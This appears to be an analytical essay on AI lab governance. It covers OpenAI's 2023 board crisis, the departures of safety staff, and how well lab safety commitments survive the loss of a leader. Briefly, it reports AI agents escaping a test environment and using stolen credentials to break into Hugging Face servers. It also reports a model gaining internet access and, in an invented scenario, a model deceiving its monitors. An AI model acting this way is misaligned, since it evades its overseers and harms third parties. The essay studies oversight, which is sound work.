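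Testimony in 2026 made that distinction harder to maintain. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a competing AI company, had sued Altman and OpenAI for abandoning the nonprofit's purpose. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), the trial began in April in federal court in Oakland, California, and the witnesses included Musk, Brockman, Sutskever and Taylor.

Murati's testimony bears most directly on safety. OpenAI had an internal deployment safety board that reviewed new models before release. Peters reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* that Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her the legal department had decided one new model did not need this review. If Murati is right, the directors' complaint about candor was partly a complaint about safety, because a review cannot stop a dangerous release if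 the chief executive can mislead people about whether it is required.

Toner testified that Murati and Sutskever had supplied the documents behind the board's decision, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. Sutskever said he had considered Altman's removal for about a year. Shivon Zilis, who had left the board before the dismissal, recalled that directors "voiced extreme concern" when OpenAI released ChatGPT without properly informing them, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*.

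Toner was also unimpressed by the review process itself. According to Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge, she described building AI models as "more like alchemy than chemistry" and thought the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Skipping such a crude review might not have made a model more dangerous, but a company that lets its leader do so may also let him skip a better one.

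Altman testified, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," Axios reported. OpenAI argued that Musk had sued mainly to damage a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Several witnesses also had reasons to see Altman unfavorably. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats when he returned, Zilis works for another of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, and Murati now runs a rival AI company. Murati's claim about the legal department is stronger evidence than the general complaints because it concerns a specific statement that documents or other witnesses could contradict.

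### Would OpenAI have survived without him?

Murati mistrusted Altman but did not want him to go. She testified that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification and had feared the company would collapse. The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos distrust* quotes her testimony that "OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart." When Altman texted her during the crisis to ask whether things were moving in a good direction, she replied, "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026). She was discussing his return with him while privately supporting the board's original decision, so her position that weekend is hard to establish.

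In a May 2024 podcast interview, Toner said that staff had heard only two options, Altman's immediate return or the destruction of OpenAI, when others existed. Employees wrote in their letter that the directors had said the company's destruction could be "consistent with the mission". That view might have been defensible to someone who thought OpenAI was becoming dangerous, but it gave employees with mortgages and unsold shares a reason to sign the letter.

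No one carried out the threat, so it is unknown how many would have left. The signatories wrote only that they "may choose to resign". Signing also became easier as the list grew, because employees who would have preferred to stay at a functioning OpenAI had little reason to stay at an empty one. Some might have changed their minds after a week under a credible successor who explained the decision, but the directors had no such successor, and the company might not have held together that long.

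A mass move to Microsoft might also have made safety worse. The researchers would have continued the same work with Microsoft's computers, but under a company with shareholders and no nonprofit board above it. OpenAI's directors could have kept their legal authority but lost nearly everyone they wanted to oversee.

### Safety teams after the return

OpenAI created a Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI then dissolved it.

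Leike gave his reasons publicly, writing that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune (2024) reported at the time that Sutskever, by contrast, was "confident" that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. He then founded a company devoted to safe AI.

Other safety researchers had already gone. William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo had left, and OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner for allegedly leaking information (Fortune, 2024). The company had also fired a second researcher, Pavel Izmailov, who had also spent time on the safety team, according to Woo and Palazzolo in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. By August 2024, about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within months, according to Fortune (2024). Kokotajlo estimated that their number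 had fallen from roughly 30 to 16. John Schulman, another co-founder, moved to the rival lab Anthropic, and Murati left in September.

Departing employees also had a financial reason to keep quiet. Until May 2024, under OpenAI's exit agreements, they could lose equity they had already earned if they criticized the company. Altman apologized and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity. The public explanations for leaving therefore come disproportionately from people willing to risk a lot of money, who may have been the angriest.

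OpenAI continued to close or rearrange its safety teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* lists two more closures. The AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI, ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. The Mission Alignment team lasted 16 months, until February 2026, and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" before resigning in July. Closing a team removes a manager whose job is to argue for its work, though its members may continue that work elsewhere in the company.

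OpenAI also published the first version of its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, less than a month after Altman's return. The company had set up the team responsible for it before the crisis. The framework required tests for dangerous abilities in four areas: cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomous action, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also set levels of risk above which the company would not release a model or develop it further.

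In April 2025, OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework. It removed persuasion from the dangers the framework tracks and left it to other policies. It also allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection, provided it announced the change and judged that overall risk would not rise much. This clause means that a competitor's carelessness can lead OpenAI to weaken its own rules. One argument for it is that a lab that holds back alone may lose customers to a less careful one without making anyone safer.

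The people in charge of applying the framework changed repeatedly. OpenAI reassigned the first head of preparedness, Aleksander Mądry, to research on AI reasoning in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had left the role by the time of the rewrite, and OpenAI said several teams now shared the work.

Johannes Heidecke had run safety systems at OpenAI since 2024, including tests of models for dangerous abilities. He left in July 2026, after the company merged safety and research under one vice president, Mia Glaese. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work had become harder to coordinate because OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and release cycles had shortened, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). He argued that the merger would involve safety staff earlier in decisions about models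 and launches. Critics replied that people who report to the head of research have less power to delay what researchers build, The Next Web reported. Uber's self-driving unit had a similar weakness, because the manager who ran its tests also judged their risks.

Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, also left in July, and that Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left by mid-August after less than a year. That summer, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

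### The three researchers dismissed in October 2026

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang was a program manager.

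ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's claims that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the details.

OpenAI's investigation of three safety researchers, whom it later fired, reportedly began after a September article about Astra, an OpenAI model whose design was said to improve its performance but make its reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI suspected a leak. Its security staff asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarizes reporting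 by the Wall Street Journal. The staff found conversations with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety group Redwood Research, in which some messages were set to disappear.

The researchers deny leaking anything confidential. In a four-page letter on October 8, they wrote that such abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past", and they worried that the company would use their case to restrict METR's access. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports each researcher's account. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that he was fired for how he communicated with METR, and replied that "talking to METR was my job". Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and that she had asked IT to remove it. Balesni said the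 three were fired for putting safety before the company's short-term interests.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and disappearing messages leave little to publish. Both accounts could be partly right. A lab has good reason to guard model designs that a thief could use, and a researcher can break a sensible rule for an admirable purpose. But the company had helped put the three in an awkward position, because it wanted outside scrutiny and employed people to provide information for that scrutiny.

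Whoever is right, staff who don't know why their colleagues lost their jobs can't tell which conversations are safe, so they may avoid legitimate ones. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked Altman on October 29 to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information. Their letter also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

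### Why safety staff left

Staff may have left because of the failed dismissal or the company's commercial growth, or because people in AI change jobs often. The evidence is good enough to reject ordinary turnover as a full explanation for the 2024 departures, but not to separate the effects of the dismissal from those of commercial growth.

The 2025 *State of Talent Report* from the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated what share of employees were still at each lab two years after joining. The table's last column applies each lab's rate to a team of 30 over eight months, about the period in which Kokotajlo's count fell by 14.

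| Lab | Still there after two years | Expected departures from a team of 30 in eight months |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 2 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 4 |
| Meta | 64% | 4 |

At OpenAI's ordinary rate, about 4 of the 30 would have left. Even if Kokotajlo, a critic of the company, overstated the departures by 50%, more than twice the expected number left. Safety researchers were probably in greater demand than the average employee, and colleagues who resign together can produce a sudden loss by chance, but turnover on this scale needs some further cause.

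The labor market better explains many later exits. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reports that at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week of February 2026, including Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic. Researchers also return, and Drew reported that OpenAI rehired three from Murati's company at once. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI lost its chief revenue officer, its former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy, as well as its safety leaders. Axios's sources attributed those changes mainly to strategy before an expected share offering. No lab publishes retention figures for safety staff, so it is impossible to tell whether OpenAI loses them faster than its competitors.

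The failed dismissal could explain the timing of the 2024 losses. Sutskever lost his board seat, as did Toner and McCauley, two other directors who had taken safety seriously. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI within six months. The study of veterinary hospitals found that people with a good relationship with a departing leader were more likely to follow, and several of those who left OpenAI had worked for Sutskever. Employees who cared most about safety had also just learned that the board could not enforce a dismissal.

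Disagreements about safety at OpenAI predated the dismissal. They were part of the reason a group of researchers, including Dario Amodei, left around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that he was already concerned about the changing culture before the dismissal, and that the removal of the safety-focused directors confirmed his concerns. The dismissal may therefore have hastened departures that would have happened anyway. The same distrust could have led directors to dismiss Altman and researchers to leave, which is the selection effect within a single company.

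An explanation based on commercial growth fits what departing employees said. Leike blamed the focus on products, and Fortune reported in October 2024 that Murati often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team. Fortune also reported that twelve former employees later asked to support Musk's case in court, accusing OpenAI of betraying the nonprofit mission that had attracted them. The company's value rose about tenfold, from $86 billion at the time of the dismissal to the $852 billion cited in *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026). Chen's memo shows that the pace of releases was straining safety work in 2026.

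Growth alone can't explain all of OpenAI's departures, because Anthropic also grew very quickly and, on SignalFire's figures, kept more of its staff. A company that recruits people by promising to put safety first may keep them through rapid growth as long as they believe the promise. The effects of the dismissal and of growth at OpenAI are also hard to separate after November 2023, because the directors most likely to slow the company down had gone and the staff who had demanded Altman's return had a financial interest in its expansion. The most plausible explanation for the 2024 resignations is that commercial pressure had already strained relations and the failed dismissal then prompted people to leave. By 2026, growth and ordinary job changes probably mattered more.

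### Pauses and new safeguards

Some of OpenAI's actions in 2026 do not fit a story of steady decline. In August, it announced a two-week pause in some of its training. From September 20 to October 1, it stopped training and testing its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access. Stopping its most valuable work for 11 days suggests that the company cared about more than speed. OpenAI described this second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), along with a new requirement for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for its next use.

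OpenAI also brought in METR to examine the Hugging Face incident, and METR published a detailed report in August. According to Constantin, OpenAI said in October that its new monitoring system flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the incident. That is encouraging, but detecting a break-in is easier in a replay than in live use because the engineers already know there is something to find.

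OpenAI took these measures under the chief executive its board had tried to remove, and after many of its best-known safety researchers had left. The measures also followed incidents and public criticism, as the reforms at Uber and Boeing did, so outside pressure may explain them better than any change in Altman's priorities. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to continue its pause until independent oversight was in place, but by the company's account, the pause had ended four weeks before they wrote.

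## Which frontier lab safety commitments would survive the loss of a leader

OpenAI's management decided on both of its pauses in 2026, so a new chief executive could have ended either one. Other safety commitments at frontier labs would be harder to drop. How well a commitment would survive a sudden change of leader depends on who can undo it, how fast they can do so, who would notice, and whether it continues by default. A monitoring system keeps running until a successor switches it off, but a successor can end a promise by never acting on it.

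### Promises that depend on the chief executive

Some of Anthropic's newest commitments would be among the easiest to undo. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two of them on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, while it improved its security and the model's alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). It would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models.

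Amodei describes these steps as voluntary and hopes to formalize them over time. The delay expires in January, and a successor who arrived in December could start training early. The 14-day wait is an experiment, so a successor could drop it with any new model.

Losing Anthropic's 14-day wait might not matter much. Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 14 days is far too short to make the race between labs noticeably safer. Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, according to a reader's reply to *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), and that change may last longer. A successor could move the researchers back, but this would take longer than changing a date, and the researchers would certainly notice.

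Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have much the same access as employees. They could notice if a successor quietly dropped the wait. But the company controls their access, so a successor could end it. Their departure would at least warn the public that something had changed.

A successor can drop such promises as quickly as a chief executive can make them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in late October from the company's stock market filing that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. Amodei announced the delay five weeks later.

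### Company frameworks and internal systems

A written framework gives staff something to cite when a new chief executive wants to move faster. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites this evidence and the Hugging Face break-in as signs of growing risk that called for stronger safeguards. By then, the framework had outlasted several of the people in charge of applying it. But management can rewrite the framework, as it did in April 2025.

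OpenAI's safety cases are newer and less settled. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star" and says the company expects its initial guidelines to change. A successor could therefore accept much weaker safety cases without openly abandoning the policy. The engineers who write the safety cases would probably notice, but outsiders might not.

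The company's technical safeguards should last longer by default. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A successor would inherit a working system that costs little to keep. But nobody might dare to use it, because an engineer who halted an expensive training run in a new chief executive's first week would not know how that person would react. Management could also switch the system off, as Uber did with Volvo's emergency braking.

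### Anthropic's trust and its founders' vote

Charters and trusts protect the power to choose who sets safety rules more than they protect any particular rule. Anthropic divides this power between an independent trust and its seven co-founders.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public, describes how voting power is divided. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. A company owned by the co-founders holds another, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither share entitles its holder to profits. Employees other than the founders can vote their shares only on a limited set of matters.

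Anthropic's seven founders can keep their voting majority while owning very little of the company. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder has about 240 million ordinary shares, and that a block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company. This implies that the founders together own about 10%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. They would then own about 2% of the company and still have 50.1% of the vote.

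Removing Amodei would not end the founders' control. Their special share disappears only after the number of founders in the founders' company has stayed below three for 90 days, so at least five of the seven would have to leave it. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use the share, its votes are split in proportion to the public shareholders' votes. A dispute among the founders over a dismissal could therefore give outside investors the deciding vote on general matters, at least temporarily.

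Anthropic has also planned for its founders' eventual departure. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once the founders' special share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms. This would slow a hostile investor trying to take over the board. The trust would still elect the majority of directors.

The trust could respond to a careless successor only indirectly, because it has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). If a new chief executive dropped the 14-day wait, the trustees could complain or advise, but they would need directors willing to overrule or dismiss the chief executive to reverse the decision.

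*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance) describes the trustees' right to advance notice of certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. The trustees would therefore probably learn of a sale before it happened, but they might not learn of a shorter safety test in time.

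Empty seats can weaken the trust further. In early October 2026, before the share sale, the trust was entitled to choose four of Anthropic's seven directors, but one of those four seats was vacant. The three directors it had chosen could not outvote the other three. The chief executive could normally break a tie, but not when they had a conflict of interest, such as in a vote on their own dismissal. A motion to dismiss them would still have needed a majority to pass.

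Anthropic can also amend the trust. Under the design it announced in 2023, most changes would require agreement between the trustees and the company, but a large enough supermajority of stockholders could make them without the trustees' consent. Finding no such override in the company's charter, loops concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time. Mowshowitz concludes that under the new structure, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

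When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, employees had no vote and had to threaten to leave. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei at Anthropic, the other founders and the staff might have the legal power to overrule the trust. This would protect a careful chief executive from a mistaken board, but it would also let employees with valuable shares protect a careless chief executive.

Anthropic's legal form protects its safety commitments less than its trust does. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance stockholders' interests against its stated purpose and the interests of the people it affects. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by Anthropic, describes this requirement as giving directors "legal latitude" to consider the harm that releasing a model might do to others. The board under a new leader could consider that harm and still release the model.

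### How other labs differ

OpenAI's nonprofit still controls the company, although the arrangement has changed since 2023. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Under terms announced by Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, the foundation's safety committee can require safeguards or halt a release. The committee's chair does not sit on the company's board. The company must also tell the attorney general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

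A successor to Altman would face a committee with formal power to say no and a state official who could object if the company tried to abolish it. But nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at the time of the restructuring, so they might be reluctant to block something they had approved as company directors. The committee also depends on managers to tell it what they are building. OpenAI still depends on its staff and suppliers, as it did in 2023.

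Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, so Alphabet's management can replace its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, without the approval of an independent safety board. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind had spent years asking its parent for more independence, and that the parent ended the talks without granting it. Hassabis's departure would be less likely than Altman's to endanger the whole organization, because Alphabet has its own revenue, computing power and compliance staff. But a successor would answer to executives who also have to defend Google's search and advertising business. Above those executives, Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of Alphabet's votes.

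Elon Musk has even more control over xAI. SpaceX bought it in February 2026, and Musk runs SpaceX and holds most of its votes. A board would find it very hard to force him out, so xAI is more likely to lose its leader through death, illness or his own choice. Few of xAI's safety commitments have an independent overseer who would remain after he was gone.

xAI also shows how quietly an owner can change a company's legal purpose. It began as a public benefit corporation, like Anthropic, but gave up that status by May 2024. CNBC reported the change in August 2025, more than a year later. A legal form protects the public little if the owner can abandon it and hardly anyone checks.

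### What the law would require of a successor

State laws are harder to escape because nobody at a lab can repeal them. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a frontier safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also bars them from punishing safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities or to responsible colleagues, but it does not protect staff who talk to journalists or outside research groups.

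SB 53 largely lets a company decide what goes in its framework. A successor could raise the level of danger at which the lab stops training, as long as the company published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This requirement makes it hard to weaken the framework secretly.

Labs can strengthen a chief executive's promise with little effort by writing it into their frameworks. If Anthropic did this with the 14-day wait, a successor would have to follow it or explain publicly why it was removed.

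New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and will require annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). These audits could reveal whether a successor follows the framework in practice, but a chief executive who took over in January 2027 might run the lab for a year or more before the first audit.

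The fines are small for companies of this size. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. Publicity or the risk of stricter laws would probably deter a successor more than the fine.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026, is voluntary but has earlier deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. A successor who withdrew would embarrass the company in front of President Trump, which may be a stronger deterrent than a $1 million fine. But the accord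 also depends on Trump, and it may matter much less once he leaves office, or if he loses interest sooner.

The table compares the main commitments. The times are rough estimates.

| Commitment | Who can undo it | How fast | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training delay and 14-day wait | The chief executive | Within a day | Staff and embedded evaluators |
| OpenAI's safety cases | Management | Days, or gradually | Mainly the staff who write them |
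| OpenAI's halt system | Management | Within a day | Engineers |
| Published safety frameworks | Management | Days | The public, within 30 days |
| White House accord | The company or the president | Within a day | Federal officials, then the press |
| Trust's power over Anthropic's board | Trustees and company together, or founders and employees | Weeks or months | Trustees and shareholders |
| Foundation's power over OpenAI's board | The foundation and the company | Months | State attorneys general |
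| State laws | State legislatures, Congress or the courts | Usually months or years | Everyone |

Commitments near the bottom of the table are harder to undo, but they control less of a lab's daily work. For example, no state law requires a lab to wait before using a new model for research. The most specific precautions therefore tend to be the easiest for a successor to drop.

### Nvidia without Jensen Huang

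Nvidia's change of leadership is now a partial test of this question. On November 12, 2026, the company announced that Jensen Huang, its co-founder and chief executive for 33 years, had resigned with immediate effect and left the board. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive and kept her existing role. The board began a search for a permanent successor and appointed its first chair, Harvey Jones, a former chief executive of the software company Synopsys.

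The Sunday before Huang resigned, Nvidia's board said it would investigate his relationship with a Chinese technology executive whom US officials reportedly believed to be a spy, but it still supported him. On Wednesday, the New York Times reported that he had also had a relationship with an Nvidia executive who worked under him. He resigned the next day, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* (Martin, 2026).

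Nvidia calls this a resignation, and the board has not said that it forced Huang out. Researchers might classify the departure differently depending on their method. Huang was 63, so under Parrino's rule it would count as voluntary unless the press reported that the board had pushed him out. A coder who read the news coverage might well record a dismissal for personal conduct.

Nvidia mainly makes chips, so it is an imperfect stand-in for a frontier lab, but it has signed the accord. Huang left 49 days before the deadline for hiring an auditor and forming a safety team, and 80 days before the standards for internal controls are due. When the White House announced those dates on December 3, Nvidia was still among the six companies that had agreed to them. So the commitment has survived its first three weeks under an interim chief executive, but it is too early to know whether Nvidia will meet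 the deadlines.

Its announcement provides little evidence either way. Jones expected operations, customer commitments and the product roadmap to continue without interruption, and Kress said the company was focused on its customers, partners, developers and shareholders. Neither mentioned safety or the accord, but a company trying to calm investors five days before its quarterly results would probably not have mentioned them anyway.

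Nvidia published those results on November 17, as scheduled. Securities law sets a deadline for quarterly reports, and a large finance department prepares them every three months whoever is in charge. A new safety team has no such routine. Someone has to choose its leader, decide what that person can stop and set the team's budget, and Kress now has two jobs. Nvidia would not be much safer if it kept its promise by giving existing staff a new title before the December deadline.

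Customers may put some pressure on the company. Martin reports that at least one had delayed a purchase because of the investigation into Huang, and that a few were uneasy about security. But they were worried about spying and compliance rather than the dangers of powerful AI models.

### Succession plans and founders with extra votes

A board can prepare for a sudden departure by planning the succession. Cvijanović, Gantchev and Li (2022), in *CEO Succession Roulette*, studied 3,280 changes of chief executive at US companies between 1994 and 2010. Only 12.9% followed a succession plan that the company had disclosed at least a year earlier.

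Companies that followed a succession plan were 6.6% less likely to force out their chief executive and about 7.1% less likely to appoint an interim one. They also lost fewer other senior executives. Their share prices were less volatile in the successor's first year, and most of the decline in volatility after the successor took over came in that year, while at other companies it took longer. Cvijanović and colleagues think investors could judge the successor sooner because they already knew what the board was looking for.

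For a given fall in performance, companies with a plan were also more likely to replace their chief executive, which suggests that plans made boards more willing to act. This is consistent with their lower rate of forced departures if boards with plans dismiss fewer people but choose more carefully whom to dismiss.

Cvijanović and colleagues may have overstated the benefits of succession plans, because they counted a company as having a plan only if it referred to the plan when it described the departure. If 10 of 100 companies with plans panicked after a scandal, ignored their plans and appointed an interim chief, those 10 would count as companies without plans, and planning would look more reliable than it was. The researchers found that companies followed their plans in virtually all cases, which suggests this problem is small. But well-run companies may also be more likely to write plans,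 and matching cannot fully correct for that.

The succession plans in this study were also quite general. They described how the board would assess and develop candidates but did not name any. A lab could go further by choosing an emergency successor, listing its safety commitments with a person responsible for each, and barring an interim chief from weakening any of them without the board's approval. None of the studies described here tested such a plan, though it might have helped OpenAI's board in 2023.

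Extra votes for founders are a less reliable way to keep a leader in place. They have become common. In 2025, 41% of US companies that went public had more than one class of shares, according to data from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Founders with extra votes appear to leave about as often as other founders once mergers are excluded. The votes can protect a founder from hostile shareholders, but not from illness, exhaustion, scandal or a quarrel with a co-founder. A lab whose founders control the vote therefore needs a succession plan as much as any other.

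### An invented lab's first 90 days

A hypothetical case shows how the different kinds of commitment could fare. A lab's board dismisses its chief executive on December 7, 2026, and appoints the chief financial officer as interim chief. The lab has signed the White House accord, is subject to all three state laws and has a safety team of 40. The dismissed chief had promised to wait 14 days before using any new model for capabilities research. The interim chief wants to show the board good results but is not reckless.

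| Day | Date | Invented event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | December 7 | The board dismisses the chief executive |
| 3 | December 10 | A new model finishes training, and the interim chief cuts the wait from 14 days to 3 |
| 24 | December 31 | The lab hires an auditor and forms a safety team under the accord |
| 25 | January 1 | The New York and Illinois laws take effect |
| 30 | January 6 | The interim chief raises the danger threshold in the lab's framework |
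| 50 | January 26 | A model deceives its monitors and reaches the internet, and engineers halt it |
| 53 | January 29 | Deadline for reporting the incident to New York |
| 55 | January 31 | Deadline for standards on internal controls under the accord |
| 60 | February 5 | Deadline for publishing the new framework under California law |
| 65 | February 10 | Deadline for reporting the incident to California |
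| 88 | March 5 | The board appoints a permanent chief executive |

The chief executive's promise lasts three days. The researchers start using the new model on December 13 instead of December 24, and no law requires the lab to tell anyone. The framework lasts a month, and the public may not learn about the weaker threshold for another 30 days, after the incident has already happened under it. The halt system works because the interim chief had no reason to remove it.

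The legal duties would survive the loss of a leader, but they mostly require labs to disclose information after an incident, and they may not apply to less serious incidents. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers a model that deceives its developers in a way that makes a catastrophe substantially more likely, but it might not cover a brief connection to the internet that harmed nobody.

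The 40-person safety team would look almost intact after three months. About 38 members would remain if 2% left each month, and about 35 if 4% left. The board could easily dismiss a difference of three people as chance. More might leave later, once they knew who the permanent leader would be.

Better preparation could make the most difference in the first month. If the board had required its safety committee to approve any weakening of safety rules under an interim chief, neither the wait nor the threshold could have changed without a recorded vote. The committee might still have agreed, but someone would have had to defend the change. The requirement would also make it harder for an interim chief to replace a rule that was not working.

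All of this assumes that the board does not reverse the dismissal within days, as OpenAI's did.

### Protecting the wrong leader

Protections that help a careful leader resist investors can also keep a careless one in power. If Anthropic's founders decided that the AI race mattered more than safety, ordinary shareholders could not outvote them. The founders also face commercial pressure. In Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, the company plans to use AI to improve AI and warns that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do so.

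The trust is the main safeguard against this, but it has its own weaknesses. Its trustees choose their own successors, so an outsider cannot easily replace trustees who neglect their duties. The four current trustees come from global health, national security, economics and physics. Mowshowitz thinks they make a good governance body but not an AI safety body. They might need technical expertise to recognize a dangerous training run, though perhaps not to recognize a dishonest chief executive. KSL reports that Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president, also sits on the board's nominations and governance committee.

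Protection also becomes riskier with time. If 80 of 100 protected founders were careful at first and 5% of the careful ones gave in to commercial pressure each year, about 62 would still be careful after five years, and nobody could easily remove the other 38. Weaker protection has a drawback too, because investors might replace careful founders as well as careless ones, and would usually gain more from replacing the careful ones.

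A lab can avoid some of this dilemma by making its safety rules harder to change than its leader. At Naval Reactors, the director serves a fixed term, but only a new law can remove the office's authority over safety. Similarly, a lab's board could remain free to dismiss the chief executive for any reason, but nobody could weaken the safety framework without the consent of a committee that the chief executive did not choose.

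On paper, the power held by OpenAI's foundation comes closest to surviving the loss of a leader, since its safety committee can halt a release whoever runs the company. Anthropic's trust can change who leads the company but cannot directly stop a model. Either arrangement would fail if the people with the power to act did not know what the lab was doing, or feared that staff would leave if they acted.
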